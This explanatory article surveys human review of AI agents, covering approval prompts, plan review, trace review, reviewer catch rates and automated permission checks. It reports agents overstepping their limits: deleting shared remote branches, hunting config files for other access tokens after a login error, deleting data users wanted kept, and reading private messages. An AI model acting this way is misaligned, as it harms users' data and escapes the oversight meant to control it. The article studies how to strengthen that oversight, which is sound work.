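# Human review of AI agents: reviewer workload, decision records and agreement between reviewers

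## What does it mean for a person to review an AI agent's work?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or using websites. Most current agents consist of a large language model and software that carries out the actions the model chooses. In human review, a person approves those actions or judges the finished work. Review is part of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, people both monitor the system and intervene when something is wrong, so someone who reads about an agent's actions but has no power to change anything is not overseeing it.

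A person who asks a chatbot for a command still decides whether to run it, but giving the same task to an agent hands over that decision and many others. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe this as a shift from making individual decisions to overseeing their execution, and add that delegation does not remove responsibility.

### A request to clean up old branches

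An example from the AI company Anthropic shows where a person can step in. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes examples adapted from the company's internal log of incidents in which its agents went further than users intended. In one, a user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project, and it can be on a programmer's own computer (a local branch) or on a server shared by the team (a remote branch). The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

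The agent listed the branches and deleted them using tool calls. In a tool call, the model produces a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software executes it and returns the result. The stored record of the whole run is a trace, which some developers call a transcript or trajectory. Here it would contain the user's request, any reasoning the model wrote out, the two commands and the server's replies. OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows* also includes automatic guardrails and handoffs between agents in a trace.

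A trace differs from an outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that writes "Your flight has been booked" at the end of its transcript. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the branches, the outcome is which ones are still on the server.

A person could have reviewed this work before it began, at the delete command, or after it ended. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an open-source application for supervising agents, with a separate mechanism for each of these points: co-planning, action approval and answer verification.

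### Before the work: plan approval

In plan approval, the agent investigates, writes down the steps it intends to take, and waits. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists a Claude Code user's options. The user can accept the plan and let the agent proceed under automated checks, accept it but approve each edit by hand, or send the agent back to planning. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar arrangement for the company's coding agent.

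The project is still unchanged at this stage, so there is normally nothing to undo, but the reviewer sees only what the agent intends to do. A plan that said "delete remote branches older than six months" would probably have exposed the misunderstanding, while one that said "remove stale branches" would have carried the request's ambiguity into the commands. In both products the reviewer is the user, the person most likely to know what the request meant.

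### During the work: the approval prompt

An approval prompt stops the agent before one action until a person allows or refuses it. Claude Code's Manual mode shows these prompts before most actions that edit files, run system commands or reach the network. The reviewer sees the exact command, which is more specific than a plan but covers much less. To judge the deletion, the user would have to read the pattern, work out which branches it matches, and notice that those branches are on the shared server. Refusing the command would prevent the deletion but would not undo anything the agent did earlier in the run.

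How much the reviewer can see at this moment is a design choice. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a system in which the agent submits a proposal and waits while the user inspects it in a browser, with different views for emails, plans and code. The user can correct the proposal as well as approve it. For changes to computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) goes further and has the reviewer judge a "bundle" in place of a chat transcript. The bundle contains:

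- the proposed change and its preconditions
- the required validation checks
- a plan for introducing the change in stages
- the conditions and steps for reversing it
- pointers to the supporting evidence in the trace

An equivalent bundle for the branch deletion would list each branch by name, with its last author and a way to restore it.

The agent's user normally answers these prompts, though a specialist may answer them when the action affects critical systems. Software has begun to take over the routine ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace them by default on several subscription plans from August 2026. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

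### After the work: traces and products

A person who reviews the work after the agent has finished can use the trace, the product and the outcome. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a study of people reviewing completed agent tasks, sorted their actions into output checks, workflow checks and cross-checks between the two. In the branch example, an output check means opening the server's branch list to see what remains, and a workflow check means reading the commands. A cross-check compares the two, for instance to see whether every branch that the pattern matched was old.

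Sun and colleagues point out that the evidence needed to check one decision may be spread across messages, tool results and intermediate files. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the branch case, an agent tidying up after a session decides to delete saved data that the user had required it to keep.

At this stage, a reviewer can undo some of an agent's actions but not others. Claude Code saves checkpoints, and a user can rewind the edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools. Anthropic notes in its documentation that rewinding does not reverse file changes made by system commands. Rewinding also would not bring back a branch on a remote server. Anthropic describes the branch deletion as irreversible, which is somewhat too strong as a general statement. According to GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request*, a user can restore a deleted branch if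 it was the source of a closed pull request (a proposal to merge one branch's changes into another). Microsoft's *Restore a deleted Git branch from the web portal* covers recovery on Microsoft's service, either through the website or by uploading a local copy again. Recovery depends largely on whether a copy survives and whether somebody notices the loss in time. If an agent has published a confidential file, deleting it does not recall the copies that others have made.

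After-the-fact review also involves the widest range of people. A user may look over the changed lines of code. A colleague may review a pull request. At Adobe, for example, one team's agents build and verify web pages without routine prompts, and engineers then receive the finished pull requests. Specialists judge cases that require expert knowledge, and paid annotators score large batches of traces against written criteria. Gaube and colleagues stress that these are roles, not individuals, so one person can be both user and overseer. Reviewers further removed from the original request need more of its context in writing. A paid annotator, for example, can only infer what the user meant by "old branches".

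### The stages of a review workflow

A person reviews a single approval prompt entirely on one screen. An organisation that runs agents every day needs a more explicit process with six stages: capturing the trace, selecting cases, assigning them, judging them, recording the judgement and acting on it.

Capture comes first because a reviewer can judge only what was stored. A list of the remaining branches helps little without a list of those that existed before. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of tool-using agents, gives its human reviewers the relevant state of the environment before and after the disputed actions, and the difference between the two. The next step is selection, which determines which traces a person will read. A team may draw a random sample, follow up complaints, or use escalation, which means sending a case to a person instead of letting software decide it.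 *BLINDSPOT* escalates a trace when, for example, its automated judges reach materially different verdicts.

The selected cases enter a review queue, a list of cases waiting for a person's judgement. Langfuse's *Annotation Queues* describes how this works in an ordinary commercial tool. A team creates a queue, chooses the dimensions reviewers will score, and adds traces. It can also assign specific people to the queue. Each reviewer opens a case, enters scores and comments, marks the case complete and moves to the next. The rubric is the set of written questions and criteria that reviewers apply. In *BLINDSPOT*, the reviewer works from a packet that includes the user's objective, the relevant policy, the disputed part of the trace, the automated verdicts and a summary of why those verdicts differ.

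Acting on the result is a separate stage because marking a case complete does not fix anything. Someone has to restore the branches and tell the colleagues who were working on them, and also consider whether the agent needs a new rule, perhaps that a vague request never authorises deletion on a shared server. Gaube and colleagues separate these two responses into real-time oversight, where people correct a single output before it does harm, and systemic oversight, where they look across many cases and change the system or the way people use it. They model both as a loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then monitor the effects.

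### Why the purpose matters

People often describe all of these arrangements as keeping a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to several separate origins. In aviation, the person must prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the person supplies feedback for training. An agent's user may do all three with one click, but a process that suits one purpose can work badly for another.

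To prevent harm, a reviewer needs the authority to stop or reverse an action and must review it while that is still possible. This kind of review should concentrate on dangerous cases. Gaube and colleagues would judge its success by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise asks for a tangible effect on outcomes, including fairness and accountability.

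To measure an agent's quality, reviewers need cases that represent its ordinary work, because a team that reads only suspicious traces cannot infer how often the agent fails overall. Speed matters less, and the runs may take place in a test environment. In its guide to evaluations, Anthropic recommends several attempts at each task, since an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. It also suggests that graders should often score what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents can find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. Scoring only the output is sensible for measuring competence but risky for preventing harm. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A grader who looked only at the finished task could have passed the run.

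People also review agents' work to produce labels for automated graders, which are programs, often language models, that score agent runs. Developers check and adjust the grader by comparing its scores with the human verdicts. The labels should cover both sound and faulty work, and it helps if reviewers score each dimension separately, so that developers can see where the grader's scores differ from the reviewers'. A careless label can do damage beyond its own case, because the grader may repeat the error across thousands of runs.

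Finally, review can assign responsibility. This requires a named person with the authority and information to decide, and a record of the decision, which some laws also demand. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor designs give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. A user who approves a deletion pattern they cannot interpret is in a similar position, because they take the blame if the wrong branches are deleted, but their approval does nothing to prevent it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process and wrote down the roles, they found a risk that responsibility would be unclearly divided between two designated overseers.

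### Misses, false alarms and catch rate

Measuring a reviewer's performance requires a few terms from signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to the oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. A miss is a harmful or faulty case that the reviewer lets through. A false alarm is a harmless or sound case that the reviewer stops or escalates. The catch rate is the share of harmful or faulty cases that the reviewer stops or flags. The invented counts below are for a reviewer who answers 1,000 approval prompts.

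| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 15 | 5 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless action | 49 (false alarms) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, so the miss rate is 25%. The false-alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. (Anthropic and many other developers call these last two the false-negative and false-positive rates.) Although the false-alarm rate is low, 49 of the 64 stopped actions were harmless, because harmless actions are far more common. Overall accuracy is misleading for the same reason. This reviewer is right 94.6% of the time, but someone who approved everything without looking would be right 98% of the time and catch nothing.

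The catch rate is equally uninformative alone. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) observes, rejecting everything would detect every error if false alarms had no limit or cost. The paper makes the trade-off precise with a simple model. A case is either sound or contains an error of size *b*, and the reviewer sees a noisy signal of which it is. The precision of that signal, *I*, grows with the reviewer's skill, the number of inspection steps and the help of any automated checker. If the reviewer holds the false-alarm rate at a fixed level α, the probability of a miss is

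Φ(*a* − *b*√*I*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *a* is the cut-off that corresponds to α. Suppose that *b*√*I* is 2. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the reviewer misses about 36% of errors. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 10% reduces the misses to about 24%, which is an improvement bought with more interruptions. Better evidence, enough to raise *b*√*I* to 3, reduces them to about 9% with false alarms still at 5%.

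All of these figures can be calculated only if somebody knows which cases were harmful. In an experiment, researchers can ensure this by planting the harmful actions themselves. But in the branch case, the same delete command is a serious error or exactly what the user wanted, depending on what the user meant by "old branches".

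## How often do people stop a harmful action when asked to approve it?

In its August 2026 announcement making Claude Code's automated check the default, Anthropic reported an experiment that planted a harmful action among ordinary approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Approving the command did nothing, because only the text on the screen had changed.

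Only 143 testers refused (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

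Putting these testers behind the check as a second barrier would have stopped six more commands, and 110 would still have passed both.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a request that keeps recurring, but some of the decline could reflect which testers were still answering prompts at that point. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Someone who clicks quickly also reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic's announcement does not explain how the experimenters chose when to make the swap.

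There are other reasons to treat these results with caution. Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and the testers were not risking their own projects. Some may have reasoned that a destructive command in a disposable environment was harmless. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found similar reasoning among software practitioners. They interviewed 18 who use agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The net bias is hard to guess, but it would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%.

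Anthropic also did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, or how often the check would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. It had earlier measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for the check on its employees' real traffic. The missing rates matter less for comparing the testers with the check than for understanding the testers, because a catch rate of 13.6% can come from someone who never reads the prompts or from someone who reads them and almost never refuses.

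The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that the check had let 11% of the commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in content that an agent reads.

### What a high approval rate shows

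Anthropic's usage data seem to show the same pattern. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported in March 2026. Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

That concession is more important than it looks. If 1% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and a 97% approval rate would mean that users refuse too often. More generally, let *p* be the share of requests that deserve refusal, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of requests refused is then

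*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose again that 1% of requests are harmful. A reviewer who catches all of them and wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless ones refuses about 3% overall. So does a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 2.9% of the harmless ones. The approval rate therefore doesn't distinguish the two reviewers, and Anthropic doesn't estimate what share of requests are harmful. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less attentive or agents may have proposed fewer bad commands.

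Anthropic compares the 3% refusal rate with the 39% of Claude Code's plans that users reject. The higher figure shows that users are willing to say no to the agent, but not that they examine plans thirteen times as closely. Sending a plan back takes little effort, and a user may reject a safe one because it takes a clumsy approach or leaves something out. Plans probably deserve rejection more often than single commands do. There are also far fewer of them, which leaves more time for each.

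The evidence on how people avoid prompts is clearer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two practically equivalent, since a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some time, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed.

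These users have decided that answering prompts is not worth their time, at least for some work. The 97% approval rate excludes their sessions without prompts, so it covers only the requests that people still answer.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions under the automated check. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

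This comparison uses real projects with real stakes, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have worked on different systems or given vaguer instructions. They may also have written the broad rules described above, in which case no person looked at the harmful command. A model graded the sessions, and if it tended to judge the two kinds differently, that would bias the result. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, the shares would differ even if the true rates of harm were equal.

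The data make it hard to argue that manual approval, as people practise it, is clearly the safer choice, but they provide much less evidence about careful approval. In its March article on the automated check, Anthropic wrote that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### Rules written in advance

One response to tiresome approval prompts is to let users set their preferences beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions covering email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7 went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages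 and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

Participants worked under one of three designs:

- Per-action approval: the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Model review: a model allowed 8 actions and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far.
- Standing rules: the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), and the rules then governed the day. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

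Per-action approval blocked 142 of 238 excessive actions (60%), model review blocked 166 of 308 (54%), and standing rules blocked 97 of 245 (40%). After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The adjusted gap between standing rules and model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan's correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in every design allowed nearly all required actions. With per-action approval, they refused about 6% of them, a false-alarm rate that is missing from Anthropic's experiment.

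The rules blocked a smaller share of excessive actions than per-action approval did, partly because most rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 excessive actions under this design, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them (67%), compared with 40% among people who faced the same seven actions under per-action approval.

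The people who most objected to an action, such as an assistant reading their messages, had already chosen "never", which left more permissive people to answer the prompts. This selection cannot explain the overall result, because the blocking rate already includes everything that "never" stopped. For the private messages, ten participants with standing rules blocked the action in advance, two had allowed it in advance, and 17 of the remaining 23 approved it when asked. The assistant therefore read the messages for 19 of 35 people, compared with 12 of 34 under per-action approval. If people with standing rules had refused prompts at the per-action group's rate, their design would have blocked about 61% of the excessive actions, matching per-action approval.

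The shortfall therefore comes from what people did at the prompts, and Yan's experiment cannot show why. Participants may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk by setting rules, and so treated prompts as a formality. Or they may have seen an action under an "ask" rule as something they had provisionally agreed to. Participants still approved the action in 24 of the 56 cases where they had answered "never" to a matching example before the task but had an "ask" rule when the action came up.

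The broad categories made firm rules difficult to write. "Never delete" would have stopped the assistant from removing a duplicate itinerary as well as the old timesheet. But this does not explain the rules on private information. Every action in that category during the simulated day was excessive, so "never" would not have blocked anything acceptable, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known that every action would be excessive.

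The rules also did not reliably save time. They reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants took 129 seconds in total, including setup, compared with 142 under per-action approval. That difference could easily be due to chance. The saving would presumably grow over weeks of use, since people set the rules only once. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs.

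Yan's blocking rates all cover actions beyond the user's request, which the user does not necessarily mind. Under per-action approval, for example, 30 of 34 people allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight, which many would consider helpful. Excluding that action raises the blocking rate for per-action approval from 60% to 68%.

### Does rarity explain the difference?

Yan's participants stopped about 60% of the excessive actions under per-action approval, and Anthropic's testers stopped 14% of the dangerous commands. Bad cases were also much more common in Yan's experiment. They made up 7 of the 18 actions (39%) in the simulated day, while Anthropic's testers met one in a session that could run past 50 prompts.

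Research on visual search gives good reason to expect the rarity of harmful actions to matter, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of cancer screening, describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. It also notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in real cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that the effect has been hard to reduce. The difference between the two agent experiments is smaller than the fourfold increase in the baggage task, with the miss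 rate about doubling from 40% to 86%.

When harmful actions are rare, reviewers might catch a smaller share of them because they are more reluctant to refuse or because they stop looking properly. The noisy-signal model from the discussion of catch rates can separate these explanations, because *b*√*I* measures how well reviewers can tell harmful cases from sound ones, regardless of how ready they are to refuse. Under per-action approval, Yan's participants caught 60% of harmful actions with 6% false alarms, which gives a value of about 1.8. If Anthropic's testers wrongly refused only 0.2% of harmless prompts, their value would also be 1.8, so they would have been just as able to recognise danger but far more reluctant to refuse. If they wrongly refused 3%, the overall refusal rate among real users, their value would be about 0.8, and they would have been much worse at telling dangerous commands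 from routine ones. The testers' actual false-alarm rate is missing, but it would help to decide between the two explanations.

Rarity learned during the session is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Testers who met the dangerous command early had seen few harmless prompts, yet they caught only about 17%, still far below Yan's 60%. They may have brought the expectation with them from daily work, of course. But the experiments also differ in ways that have nothing to do with rarity:

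- Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish, and the prompts interrupted it.
- Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages". The testers saw commands.
- Before starting, Yan's participants answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, and several described almost the same excessive actions that came up later.

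Each of these would help Yan's participants. The rarity of harmful requests probably explains part of the contrast, but these two studies cannot show how much. Measuring that would require an experiment that varies the share of harmful requests while keeping the task and prompts the same.

A recent problem may briefly make people more attentive. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with an agent on a series of tasks, some of which contained a defect with no visible sign. When one of these tasks came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When a correct task came between the two, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the paper describes the pattern as only suggestive. If the pattern holds, someone who sees a harmful request once a month will usually be less alert when it arrives.

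### How practitioners decide

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). Some look only at part of the request, such as the file it names (32%) or the command or title (25%). One interviewee said that reading every request would defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another admitted that they stopped caring once the requests became familiar.

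People mostly use signs of danger to decide how closely to look at a request, rather than working out what each command will do. Of those surveyed, 77% look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. Two thirds are less likely to grant a request that does not match what they asked for, and 98% are more comfortable granting read-only permission. Most would never give an agent access to sensitive data (62%) or administrator rights (56%), but only 23% rule out deletion entirely, perhaps because backups can make it reversible.

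This is a sensible way to ration attention, and a clearly dangerous command should attract that attention, which makes the Anthropic result more troubling. If most testers had looked at the command long enough to notice that it was destructive, these habits should have stopped it far more than 14% of the time, unless the artificial setting made the danger seem unreal.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of 203 developers said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to describe their own behavior favorably. By type of action, the reported share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often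 approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap too small to count as a difference.

Knowing about the risks did not help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who give agents more freedom may run into more trouble, or read more about it, so the association doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness. But it does suggest that warnings alone may not make people review more carefully.

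Salerno and colleagues conclude that when software learns a user's preferences from past answers, fifty clicks on "allow" are weak evidence that the user wants it to take the same action without asking in future. The user may have been tired or in a hurry.

### Prompts that show commands instead of effects

Reading an approval prompt carefully helps little when the prompt lacks the information needed to judge the action. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from pages where users report software faults. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, and the rest concerned security weaknesses, some demonstrated in practice. Agents had overwritten source files, erased home directories and leaked passwords. In 40% of the cases where the outcome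 was known, at least some data was permanently lost.

Human review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. A few reports involved both. These public reports show why some approvals fail, but they cannot show how often people approve or refuse harmful actions, because they include only cases where something went wrong.

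Zhong and colleagues attribute the problem to prompts that show a command but not its effect on the user's files. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to replace a single word in a file. The prompt contains a small but dense shell script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches the result. The script changes one line, but the user has to decode it to know that. A short command can be just as hard to judge. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the setup script contains, which the command doesn't show.

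Wang, Li and Tian reviewed agent products and research proposals in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) and found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. Some products ask only whether to allow "this action". Products use richer displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit, for file edits but seldom for commands.

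*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs for the approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests were unsafe only because of something that had happened earlier. In one scenario, the user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with the raw invoices.

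The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Participants had to judge for themselves whether that broke the instructions.

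| Prompt design | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 s |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 23 s |
| Instructions and full log | 68% | 13% | 39 s |
| Instructions and combined effect | 76% | 14% | 33 s |

False alarms rose along with catches, so some of the improvement might have come from people with more information refusing more of everything. The noisy-signal model suggests that this explains the smaller part of the improvement. If people who saw the short description had become suspicious enough to refuse 14% of sound requests, they would have caught about 57% of the unsafe ones, not 76%. The value of *b*√*I* rises from about 1.3 for the short description to 1.8 for the combined effect, so people were also better at telling unsafe requests from sound ones.

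Most of the gain came from supplying the information at all. Hossain and colleagues estimate that stating the combined effect reduced approvals of unsafe requests by 8 percentage points compared with the plain log, but this extra benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 20 points to an increase of 4. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each design.

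The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description, and participants rated the work as considerably more demanding. That may be acceptable for 12 decisions in a 20-minute session, but at 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes. Zhong and colleagues therefore propose asking less often and moving most of the review to the end. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files. The user sees a list of what the agent modified, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes. The system still prompts the user about actions that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret key, and these prompts name the file instead of the command. On 112 routine tasks, agents using the system succeeded as often as with ordinary prompts, and users had fewer interruptions.

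## Can people find the mistakes in a long record of an agent's work?

Reviewing an agent's work at the end of a run avoids interrupting people, but it works only if they can then find the mistakes. A long run can leave hundreds of messages, commands and screenshots, and a mistake may be in any of them or in something the agent failed to do.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of this problem at Microsoft Research, with 12 participants each. All the participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They reviewed runs by Magentic-UI, whose agent works mainly in a web browser. Magentic-UI normally shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

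### What people missed in the ordinary display

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at the recipes and 10 of 12 at the aquarium passes.

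The mistakes were small and easy to overlook. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the section on appetizers, although its heading was visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

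Participants accepted some of the wrong results even though they had noticed a problem. One saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Another noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three people who noticed this wanted to use different figures, such as the average or the highest price. The correct answer therefore depended partly on preferences that were not in the request.

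Participants found the display long and repetitive. Several focused on the final answer, and some checked further only if something in it looked unlikely. That habit is reasonable, but it misses an estimated ticket price that looks like a real one.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of a finished run. Each one linked to highlighted screenshots, and the full trace stayed available beside it.

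- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had completed. Below them it listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

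Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They could also say they had too little information, which counted as right for some tasks. The counts below correspond to the percentages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
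| Correct answers accepted | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

Reviewers did best with the specification and took longest with it. But each display had its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier mistakes. It beat the flowchart by six judgements, which is too few to show which display is better even if the tasks had been equally hard.

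The participants' explanations are more useful than the ranking. Six of the twelve accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Others were reassured just by the presence of evidence, and some did not open every screenshot behind a claim.

The aquarium task helps explain why this happens. The full trace contains the step at which the agent estimated the youth price, but a reader has to find it among all the others. A flowchart could reduce the same run to opening the website, finding the prices and comparing the costs. A reader who knows how to solve the problem will recognise these as the right steps. But the flowchart leaves out how the agent found the prices, which is where it made the mistake, so the reader approves the method without seeing that one price was an estimate.

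Hiding the process altogether does not solve this, because people using the specification found it hard to connect the separate requirements to what the agent had done. They went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display. Seeing the process also helped people find some mistakes. One participant correctly rejected an answer after seeing that the agent had skipped a required check on whether a review's author had a child.

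### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

The third study tested a display that linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant passage and screenshot. A green tick meant the requirement was met, a yellow question mark meant the agent had not found the information, and a red cross meant something contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

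The counts in this table follow from the accuracy percentages and average confidence ratings that the researchers published.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when an error was found | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when an error was found (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
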